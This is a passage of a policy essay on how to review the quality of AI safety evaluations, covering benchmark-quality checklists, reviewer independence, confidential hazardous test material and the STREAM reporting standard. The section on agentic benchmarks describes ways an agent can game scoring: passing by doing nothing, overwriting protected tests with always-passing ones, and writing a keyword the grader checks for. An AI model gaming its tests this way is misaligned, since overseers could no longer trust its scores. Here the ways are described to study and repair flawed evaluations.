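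McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BenchRisk scores and those in *BetterBench*. The two have only about 14 benchmarks in common, so this is weak evidence that they are unrelated. One plausible reason for a difference is that *BetterBench* gives credit for making test data accessible, while BenchRisk does so for keeping it from developers. Open test data helps researchers check results, but it makes benchmark scores less trustworthy for someone deciding whether to deploy a model that may have trained on the questions.

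### Passing a test without the skill

Reading the documentation reveals only some flaws. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also ran experiments. They studied benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps, and distinguished two requirements:

- *Task validity*: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to test.
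- *Outcome validity*: the scoring program records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both requirements and the quality of reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, scoring each item 1 if satisfied and 0 otherwise. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

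τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program counts these as successes if the booking database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, the tests sit in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the files without knowing the password. It can replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. Errors also occur in the other direction. Websites had changed since the release of OSWorld, a test of computer use, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

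These experiments show that a shortcut exists, but not that the models on a leaderboard used it. The evidence is stronger for CVE-Bench, a dangerous-capability evaluation that tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The scoring program only checked whether the word SLEEP, the command for a pause, appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. They also found that agents could trigger a different success signal directly from inside the test network, and that fixing this lowered success rates by another 10%.

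### Guidance and shared records

NIST has begun to write guidance on running AI evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. A companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, shows how to separate the sources of variation in scores and estimate the difficulty of individual questions. NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite), none of which is a safety evaluation.

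The best-practice document from the international network NAAIMES leaves out some of the parts of a safety evaluation that are hardest to judge. It does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret its results, or adversarial testing of safeguards. It also excludes evaluations of agents, although many of its practices apply to them.

The EvalEval Coalition, a research collaboration, collects what evaluators have reported. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a public repository for results, which feeds the coalition's *Evaluation Cards*. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the evaluation. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores diverged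 by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the cases. These figures show that outsiders rarely check scores and that checking is worthwhile. The coalition states in its guide, however, that it does not treat an undisclosed detail as an error.

### Epoch AI's examination of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, weighed the public evidence for this claim in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It examined finding and exploiting flaws separately, because a model could improve at one without improving much at the other.

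Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index for exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI attributed this view partly to results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

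The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase may have come from people searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them might be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity.

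Like a test review, Epoch AI's assessment was independent of the model's developer and considered what a particular claim requires. But Epoch AI was judging a claim about a model and using the tests as evidence, so it could compensate for a weak benchmark with 14 others. A test reviewer has to say what the weak benchmark is good for on its own, including when it is used on later models.

The appendix does contain the beginnings of such reviews. ExploitGym, for example, tests models on 898 flaws, but its makers estimated in private correspondence that only 60–70% of them allow the attack that counts as a success. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score. A hypothetical model that exploited 292 flaws would have a raw score of 33% but an adjusted score of 50%. Epoch AI also checked that its conclusions did not depend on the exact maximum. The index includes OpenAI's results on CVE-Bench,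 but the appendix does not discuss the scoring flaws that Zhu and colleagues found or whether OpenAI used the repaired version. One benchmark probably makes little difference to the index, but these issues would be central to a review of CVE-Bench.

### How the attempts compare

The last column counts safety benchmarks broadly, including tests of bias, toxicity, privacy, truthfulness and the safety of self-driving cars.

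| Attempt | Judges named evaluations or the field? | Independent raters? | Agreement between raters | Can test makers reply? | Verdict tied to a stated use? | Safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | Field | No ratings | Not applicable | Not applicable | No, though written for policymakers | None rated |
| *BetterBench* | 24 named benchmarks | Authors rate; no conflict rule in the main text | Consensus required; no statistic in the main text | Yes, through the website | No, explicitly excluded | 7 of 24 |
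| Zhu and colleagues | 10 named benchmarks | Authors rate; no conflict rule in the main text | Not in the main text | No procedure in the main text | No, tied to the target ability | 1 of 10, plus CVE-Bench |
| BenchRisk | 26 named benchmarks | No, three share an author with BenchRisk | Kappa 0.53, on one benchmark | Yes, and they may score themselves | Real-world decisions in general | 13 of 26 |
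| Bean and colleagues | Field, plus a verdict on GSM8K | 29 experts; no conflict rule in the main text | Kappa 0.52, on 46 papers | No procedure in the main text | Only for GSM8K | About 36 on alignment |
| Epoch AI | A claim about one model | Yes, of the model's developer | Not reported | No formal procedure | Yes, tied to Anthropic's claim | About 15, used as evidence |

None of the safety benchmarks in *BetterBench* or BenchRisk tests dangerous capabilities. The only dangerous-capability evaluations whose quality any of these groups assessed in some depth are tests of hacking.

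### Checklists and expert judgement

Checklists and automated checks are cheap and fast, and other people can repeat them. No panel of experts could read the more than 100,000 results behind *Evaluation Cards*, or repeat the review whenever someone adds more. A checklist also helps developers before anyone reviews their work, as the repair of CVE-Bench shows. A developer who disputes a score can challenge a specific item instead of a reviewer's overall impression.

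Checklists that people fill in by hand lose some of these advantages. Reuel and colleagues argue in *Evaluation Cards* that such checklists burden evaluators, duplicate work and have seen little uptake, so they prefer to extract the information automatically. Automatic extraction, though, depends on what developers publish. It can flag a report that omits the number of attempts, but it would not discover that an agent that does nothing passes τ-bench unless someone thought to run such an agent. Even simple yes-or-no items need judgement, as the disagreements over BBQ show.

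Experts can weigh an evaluation's flaws against each other for a particular purpose, whereas a checklist with fixed points gives the same rating whatever the purpose. Suppose a hacking test counts some failed attacks as successes. This may not matter much to a developer who wants to rule out danger, because a low score would still be reassuring, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know how fast the ability is growing.

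A signature lets readers look up the expert's qualifications and interests, and gives the expert a reputation to protect. It can also make experts reluctant to criticise colleagues, particularly in a small field. Anka Reuel, for instance, co-wrote *BetterBench*, BenchRisk and *Evaluation Cards*. COTAN keeps its raters anonymous, but its senior editor is identifiable and responsible for the verdict. Reviewers of AI evaluations could also follow COTAN in combining checklists with experts. Software could collect the run settings, engineers could try to break the scoring, and experts could make the judgement about use.

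### What reviewers can use and what is missing

A reviewer could build on existing work. BenchRisk offers a public list of failures to look for, Zhu and colleagues offer experiments for finding faulty scoring, and the EvalEval Coalition offers a growing record of results and settings. Reporting standards such as STREAM also list what developers should disclose.

These sources mostly do not judge whether a test is good enough to support a particular decision. A government official who wants to know whether a low score on a particular virology test justifies releasing a model will not find the answer in any of them. Someone would have to commission experts with no stake in the test, give them enough access to run it, and ask them about that specific decision. The test's makers would need a chance to correct errors, but not to replace the verdict with their own. The review would also have to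 be repeated when the test or the models change, and none of these projects has a standing arrangement for such reviews.

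## Setting up a review: eligibility, reviewers, access and consequences

Anyone who sets up standing reviews of safety evaluations has to decide which evaluations to cover, who may review them, what the reviewers may see, how quickly they must publish and who must take the reviews into account. Some of psychologists' rules for test reviews apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged, but the rule on eligibility does not.

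### Which evaluations qualify

The Buros Center for Testing reviews commercial tests and excludes research instruments and tests in the public domain. The same rule would exclude most safety evaluations, which researchers usually publish free of charge alongside a paper. Developers and governments rely on them anyway, so use is a better criterion than sale. An evaluation could qualify if:

- a developer has publicly cited its results as a reason to release a model, delay it or choose its safeguards;
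- a government body has used its results in a rule, a risk assessment or a purchase; or
- either of them has announced that it will do so.

Under this rule, a company's unpublished set of 40 hacking tasks would qualify once the company mentioned the results in a release report. Downloads alone would not make a student's quiz about deception eligible. Each review should cover one version of the evaluation and the use that made it eligible.

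Buros cannot review a test if the publisher does not supply the materials. Under the same rule, an AI developer could avoid a bad review by sending nothing. The review body should instead publish a short entry stating which decision the evaluation supported and that outsiders have too little information to judge it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that "insufficient evidence" be a valid finding in evaluations of AI systems, so that companies gain nothing by withholding access.

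Companies' in-house evaluations need closer review than published ones. Buros has a separate programme for proprietary tests, such as licensing exams. It spends two to three months examining the owner's documents and visiting the site, then about a month on the specific tests. A review body for AI evaluations could also visit sites but, unlike Buros, should not let owners decide whether to apply.

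Reviewers will have to leave some evaluations for later. UK AISI reports that INESIA, the French government's AI evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out which decision their results would inform. Reviewers could set priorities the same way, starting with the evaluations where a misleading score would do the most harm.

### Who reviews

A review needs someone who understands measurement and someone who understands the subject. A measurement expert reviewing a test of whether a model can attack power plant control software would see that 30 tasks are too few to tell two similar models apart, but might not know that no plant has run this software for ten years. A security engineer would know that, but might treat an average over three runs as exact. A third person should run the code and try to pass the test without the skill it is meant to measure,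 as Zhu and colleagues did with agent benchmarks.

COTAN bars reviewers from rating their own tests or those of close colleagues. This rule is too weak for AI evaluations, because one company may write the test, build the model being tested and employ many of the people who understand both. Employees of rival companies also have an interest in the outcome, since a harsh review would cast doubt on their competitor's reassuring scores.

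The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard for third-party evaluations called AEF-1. It bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in it, which Kalkar and colleagues consider strong guidance. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
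- The rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- The forum's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- Nothing stops evaluators from softening their findings in order to be invited back.

An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), gives examples of such ties. The chief executive of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties don't prove that anyone has slanted a result, but readers of a favourable review would want to know about them.

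Closing every gap would leave few people to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies. A workable rule might exclude people with strong ties and publish the weaker ones:

- *Exclude* anyone who in the past two years has worked for, advised or held shares in the test's maker, a developer whose models take the test, or a direct competitor of either. The same goes for anyone who has a close relative in that position or is discussing a job with one of these companies.
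- *Disclose* older ties, grants, joint papers, and donors with stakes in AI companies.
- *Require* that at least one reviewer has nothing to disclose.

The two-year limit is arbitrary, and a review body might well choose three years. The measurement expert is the obvious person to meet the last condition, because psychology and education departments have many people who can judge a test's reliability and have never dealt with an AI company.

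Test reviewers also depend less on developers than model evaluators do. They need the tasks, scoring code and records of past runs, and they can do many of their checks with openly available models. If they need a company's newest model, the review body should settle the terms of access beforehand. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends this for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, because it makes it harder for a developer to restrict access after a worrying finding.

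*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that control over resources matters for independence. It examined twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises. Groups that designed an evaluation without controlling its computing power, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts being able to continue without a provider's consent as part of independence. Still, it is a good reason for the review body to hold the access agreements itself, so that individual reviewers do not have to stay on good terms with a company.

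The test's maker should not choose or pay the reviewers either. Kalkar and colleagues point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies for their own ratings, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a fund whose administrator picks the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that might receive such money, but their interest doesn't make the danger of shopping for a lenient reviewer any less real.

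### Reading hazardous material

Psychological test publishers also keep some material secret, such as scoring algorithms. EFPA lets reviewers read commercially confidential material if those responsible for the review sign a non-disclosure agreement, which also binds the editors. The review must then state that its rating refers to material that reviewers saw in confidence and users do not receive. EFPA says it is then critical that the reviewers do not compete with the publisher.

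Keeping a test about making viruses more dangerous secret protects the public as well as the test's owner, and keeps the questions out of training data. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* still recommends maximum transparency by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and limits. UK AISI's summary mentions an exception for sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or hacking.

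A review body could reconcile the two by splitting the review into a public verdict and a restricted annex:

1. The reviewers read the tasks, answer key, scoring code and run records on a secure machine, for example at a government institute, and take no copies away.
2. The confidentiality agreement covers the hazardous details but not the ratings or the reasons for them.
3. The public verdict names the use under review, gives the ratings, describes the tasks in general terms and states how many of them have each kind of fault. It also carries a sentence like EFPA's about the confidential material.
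4. The annex lists the faults task by task. The test's maker receives it, along with government bodies that rely on the test.
5. If the maker thinks a public sentence is dangerous, a security officer with no tie to the maker decides whether to remove it.
6. If the maker refuses to show something, the verdict states this, and the reviewers rate the test as though the evidence did not exist.

Suppose reviewers find that 12 of 80 hacking tasks accept a wrong solution. In the public verdict, they can report that number and explain that the fault inflates scores by up to 15 percentage points. They would identify the tasks and explain how to exploit them only in the annex.

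This arrangement requires more trust than an ordinary review because the public cannot check the reviewers' work. A second team could repeat the confidential part for a small sample of reviews. Doing this for every test would be unwise, because each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

### Reply, correction and turnaround

If a developer released a new model every four months, nine would appear during one three-year print cycle of the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*. Buros releases reviews online before they are printed, and Evers and colleagues mention that COTAN updates its database monthly. Both practices spare readers the wait for a printed volume, but the reviews still take as long to produce.

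Ten weeks seems a reasonable target for reviewing a safety evaluation: six for the review itself, two for the maker's reply and two for corrections. This schedule is tight, since Buros needs three to four months for its proprietary audits, but those audits also cover the owner's general procedures.

COTAN's one-year wait before a re-review would be too long for AI, because a benchmark's makers can repair its scoring program in days. After a repair, the reviewers should repeat the attack that exposed the fault and check that the repair has not created new faults. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar retest for AI systems after a company takes corrective action, and would keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. Until the retest, the entry could state that the makers have reported a fix but nobody has confirmed it.

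Each conclusion in a review also needs its own date, because some stay valid longer than others. A finding that the scoring program works correctly holds until someone changes the code, but a finding that the tasks are hard enough may stop being true when the next model is released.

Sometimes ten weeks will be too slow. In *A Valedictory* (1995), Lee Cronbach, who chaired the committee behind the first American test standards in 1954, expected the documentation of new school assessments to lag about two years behind their use, because politicians' deadlines rushed them into operation. When an AI evaluation suddenly becomes important, reviewers could publish a provisional notice within two weeks. It would list the existing documents and any obvious faults, and leave the ratings blank.

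### What gives a verdict force

A published verdict can be ignored. Cronbach recalled a US Department of Education wall chart that ranked states by average scores on the SAT, a college admissions test taken by volunteers. These students were highly unrepresentative, but professional criticism did not get the department to drop the chart. He also noted that major reviews of testing programmes often happened only after a press attack or a political fight.

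Dutch reviews matter partly because some government institutions require adequate COTAN ratings. In Britain, publishers voluntarily submit their tests to the British Psychological Society (BPS). According to the BPS, two reviewers and two editors assess each test, and tests that meet the standard become "Registered Tests". Because submission is voluntary, users can't tell from the register whether a missing test fell short of the standard or was never submitted.

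The American testing scholar George Madaus and others wanted to make the professional standards enforceable, but Cronbach disagreed. His committee had rejected a seal of approval from the start, because any test has many possible uses and a seal cannot show which are sound. Certifying a test for one use would also discourage people from trying it for others. He also doubted that anyone could write standards definite enough to enforce yet general enough to cover even a limited area of testing.

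These are good arguments against a general seal, but weaker ones against a requirement tied to one use. A regulator could require any developer that relies on an evaluation for a release decision to cite a review covering that use, or explain why it relies on the evaluation without one. Researchers could still try the evaluation for other purposes. Cronbach's doubt about definite standards would remain, which is one reason to ask for a reasoned judgement instead of a pass mark.

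Several existing policy efforts could include such a requirement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American laws and bills. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text of the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026.

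| Lever | Status | Relevant content | How reviews could fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories document external evaluations in a model report and keep safety records for at least ten years | Reports could cite a review of each test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large developers for catastrophic risk, from 2028 | Auditors could discount badly reviewed tests |
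| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Voluntary state designation for verifiers with expertise, independence and documented methods | The state could ask for reviews of those methods |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments of very large developers every six months by licensed verifiers | Federal standards could require reviewed tests |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Voluntary | No ownership by AI companies, no payment that depends on findings, full editorial control | Members could submit their own tests |
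| Paris Call | Political declaration | A common evaluation framework, standardised publication of non-sensitive findings and a public repository | The repository could link each test to its review |

The American measures mostly regulate who evaluates, but a competent and independent auditor can still use a bad test. Forensic science deals with this problem separately, through "scientific foundation reviews" of whether an examination method works, and Kalkar and colleagues want research bodies to do comparable validation studies for AI evaluation. Illinois is probably the best place to introduce test reviews, because its audits are compulsory and the auditors have until 2028 to decide which tests to trust.

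The Paris Call is weaker because developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text contains no shared risk limits. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies.

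Government institutes could act without waiting for new laws. The ten members of NAAIMES could agree to cite a review whenever they publish results from someone else's test, and to say so when none exists. The European Commission may also soon be able to check tests itself. Its draft rules on evaluating models would let it access model weights and give it every level of access that a company's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

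### What 100 reviews would cost

The hours below are rough guesses for a catalogue of 100 eligible evaluations, 20 of which contain hazardous material.

| Task | Hours each | Evaluations | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert reviewers, 25 hours each | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Engineer runs the code and tries to break the scoring | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Editing and conflict-of-interest checks | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
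| Maker's reply and corrections | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Secure handling of hazardous material | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | | | 10,000 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, that is about six full-time people for one year. At $150 an hour, it would cost $1.5 million, plus computing. The engineer's time is the least certain assumption. If complex agent evaluations raised the average to 100 hours, the total would rise to 17,000 hours, or nearly eleven people.

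Keeping the reviews up to date takes less time. If 30 evaluations a year changed enough to need a full new review of 100 hours each, and the other 70 each needed a 20-hour check, the work would take 4,400 hours a year.

Recruiting reviewers may be harder than raising funds. COTAN completed 878 reviews between 1982 and 2010, about 31 a year, and Buros has averaged roughly 85 tests a year since 1938. A new organisation should not expect to review 100 evaluations in its first year. Twenty reviews would take about 2,000 hours and could cover the evaluations used in the most consequential decisions. Language models could do much of the engineer's work, but a developer's model should not be the only check on a test of that developer's models.

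### Should the experts build better tests instead?

Open Philanthropy argues that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. If so, scarce experts might be better employed building strong tests than reviewing weak ones. Suppose a serious dangerous-capability evaluation takes 2,000 hours to build. The 10,000 hours needed for 100 reviews would then be enough to build five. In a field with no usable test, a new one is probably worth more than the twenty reviews that could be written in the same time.

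But reviewing and building tests compete for fewer people than this suggests. Most measurement experts from psychology would not otherwise be building hacking tests. Subject experts, such as virologists with security clearance, are scarce, but they account for about 2,500 of the 10,000 hours. Reviews also make building more efficient by showing which existing tests need only repair and which need replacing. Developers will also keep using the current tests to make release decisions while better ones are being built.

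The first 20 reviews would test this. If, a year later, the makers had fixed few of the faults and no developer or government had changed how it used a badly rated evaluation, the subject experts should go back to building tests.

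## Checking the stated purpose and the documentation

A reviewer first checks what the test is for. COTAN's first key question is whether the manual states the construct, the group the test suits and the application. In the version Evers and colleagues print, a rater who answers no to any of the three skips the other questions about the test's theoretical basis and moves to the materials. One of the skipped questions is why the content is relevant to the construct, which nobody can answer if the manual doesn't name the construct.

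### The purpose of an AI evaluation

All three parts of the question apply to AI evaluations. For a set of 30 tasks on attacking power plant control software, the construct might be the ability to find and exploit flaws in such software without human help. The group is the range of models and set-ups that the test suits, perhaps only agents that can run code, since a chatbot without tools would fail regardless of its knowledge. The application is a decision, such as whether to restrict access to the model. If the manual contains only the sentence "this benchmark measures cyber capabilities", the construct is very broad, and the group and the application are missing.

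A psychological test's publisher usually states what the test is for and sells it for that purpose. AI researchers often write a test to compare models, and a developer later uses it to justify a release. A reviewer of an AI evaluation therefore needs statements of both the test makers' purpose and the developer's. *Using a Mental Measurements Yearbook Review and Other Materials*, Nitko's guide for people choosing a test, provides a form with separate lines for the user's purpose and the publisher's. If the two purposes differ, the reviewer should judge the developer's use and note that the test's makers never claimed the test was fit for that use.

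### More evidence for bigger claims

The stated purpose also determines how much evidence a test needs. According to Evers and colleagues, test authors who make more ambitious claims have a greater obligation to supply norms and validity evidence.

A single AI evaluation can be used for claims of very different ambition. In April 2025, OpenAI's model report on o3 (the document in which a developer describes its testing of a new model) included an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. This test, by the outside evaluator SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, recount. A reader could draw three conclusions:

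1. *The model answered these questions.* o3 got 59% of them right. To check this, a reviewer needs only the questions, the answer key and the records of the run.
2. *The model has this capability.* o3 is about as good as o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. This was probably wrong. OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later had them identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier format may have hit a ceiling. A claim about capability needs a validity argument, which links the score to the ability.
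3. *The model is safe to release.* o3 adds no biological risk beyond that of o1. This claim also needs evidence about who might misuse the model, which steps they could not manage without it, and whether the safeguards would stop them. A virology score contains none of this.

Developers use scores in decisions of the third kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how they use capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and needs safeguards, and warns that the tests might not reveal everything a system can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several developers have made a weaker claim, that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. A reviewer can ask for less evidence for this weaker claim than for a claim that the model lacks these capabilities,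 because a mistake would mainly lead to unnecessary safeguards.

### Rating the manual separately from the test

EFPA rates the quality of the documentation independently of the quality of the test. If a manual fully describes a reliability study, and the study shows that scores change wildly from one day to the next, the manual would get a 4 for its account of reliability and the test would get a 1 for reliability. If a test's makers ran an excellent study but never wrote it up, the manual would get a 0.

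The test's reliability would get a 0 as well, since EFPA uses this rating when there is too little information to judge. For the analysis of individual questions, a reviewer gives a 0 if the manual describes no analysis, "whether conducted or not". A reviewer who guessed instead would probably be generous to a famous laboratory and harsh to an unknown one. A guess would also hide what the test's makers need to do next. A 1 means that the reviewer found the evidence inadequate, so the makers have to improve the test or do a better study, whereas after a 0 they may only have to publish what they already know.

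EFPA also has a separate "not applicable" rating, which reviewers of AI evaluations will often need. For example, agreement between graders doesn't apply to a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is the most detailed standard for documenting dangerous-capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It rates only the reporting, so a model report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it contains enough information for outsiders to notice the flaws.

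The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the model report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat model; which results would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
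| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and resources used |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there is no such group and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk, what would have changed them, expected near-term progress, time available to consider the results, and disagreements |

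Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so an evaluation with one kind of grader and a human baseline has to meet 23 criteria.

Each criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. A report gets 0 points if it misses any of the minimum requirements, 0.5 if it meets them all, and 1 if it also meets all or most of the rest. One criterion is whether the report explains which results matter. At minimum, the report must say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them and say whether the developer set them before the test. For example, a report would earn 0.5 for stating that "a low score would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill". It would earn 1 if it added that "low" means below 60%, that science undergraduates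 score 60%, and that the developer chose this limit in advance.

McCaslin and colleagues count information only if it is in the model report itself, because they want readers to have all the evidence in one place. If the test's original paper gives human scores but the model report omits them, the report fails that criterion. A developer can still leave out hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and the report includes that party's statement about them.

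Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report for at least one evaluation, another 8 were partly met, and the remaining 7 were not met by any report. The counts for individual evaluations were lower. For its best-documented evaluation, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion.

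These gaps can change how a result looks. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

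All three raters had co-written STREAM, but they sent their ratings to the companies for comment before finalising them. They chose unusually open developers, so the average report at the time was probably worse. The ratings are a poor guide to today's reports, since the companies wrote the three documents before STREAM existed and have released several generations of models since.

In 2026, Reuel and colleagues compared paired reports by developers and outside parties on benchmarks of all kinds. The outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to rerun an evaluation, and the developers had filled in none. Developers presumably know their own settings, so they should be able to fill many of these gaps easily.

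### What a manual should contain

STREAM covers one kind of test and concentrates on what a developer should report about a particular model. A reviewer also needs to know how the test may be used and how it has changed. A manual for a safety evaluation should have ten parts:

| Part | Why the reviewer needs it | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | To judge whether the tasks resemble the dangerous step or behaviour | The manual names a field, such as biosecurity, but no actor, route or setting |
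| Intended use | To know how much evidence to ask for | The manual says what the test measures but mentions no decision |
| Excluded uses | To catch claims that the makers themselves would reject | The manual never tells users what not to conclude |
| Item sources | To judge the writers' expertise and whether models could have seen the tasks | "Experts wrote the questions", with no number, field or checking procedure |
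| Environment version | To rebuild the test, since websites, software and tools change | There is no fixed code version or date |
| Elicitation | To judge whether the model had a fair chance to show what it can do | The report mentions "custom prompting" and stops there |
| Computing budget | To tell inability from a lack of time or attempts, which can change scores a lot | A score appears without limits on time, text length or attempts |
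| Scoring rules | To check what counts as success | The reviewer cannot score a sample answer by hand |
| Known defects | To allow for faults that the makers have already found | A test with hundreds of tasks lists no faults at all |
| Change log | To know which older scores are still comparable | Two reports use the same test name but different numbers of questions |

The threat model needs the most detail. STREAM gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The example assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major obstacle for such a group, which is a reason to test whether a model can advise on them. The threat model for an alignment evaluation would describe the harmful behaviour, the kind of deployment in which it might occur and the damage it could do there.

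Scoring rules should also cover how to interpret the numbers together. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports both how often a model gives no compliant answer to harmful requests and how severe its answers are when it does comply. Severity alone would not distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does.

Few makers volunteer a list of defects, but *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, reports a measurement's flaws on the same card as the score. In one worked example, a system averaged 0.92. The framework requires minimum scores to be set in advance, and the card records that nobody had set them. It also records that the system would have failed on two dimensions if the minimum had been 0.80, which the average alone would not have shown.

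Change logs are even rarer. The closest thing in *Evaluation Cards* is an optional field where developers can mark a benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal for standardised reports, suggests enforcing consistent benchmark names and version numbers, and calls for long-term trials to test whether reports remain usable after updates.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Most of the ten parts need answers of similar length, so they should not be too much work for researchers who release their tests for free. The change log is the main burden, because someone has to maintain it after the paper is published and the researchers have moved on.

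Makers can't publish every part in full. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of disclosure about a company's internal tests. At the lowest level, outside evaluators get only assertions. At the middle level, they get the method, sample size and confidence intervals, and at the highest, the full reports with thresholds and transcripts. A reviewer usually needs the highest level, but the middle level would do for most of a public manual. Makers can often publish even a sample question in redacted form. One of STREAM's examples removes the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the task's structure and its difficulty (54th percentile of the test).

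### When two parties write the manual

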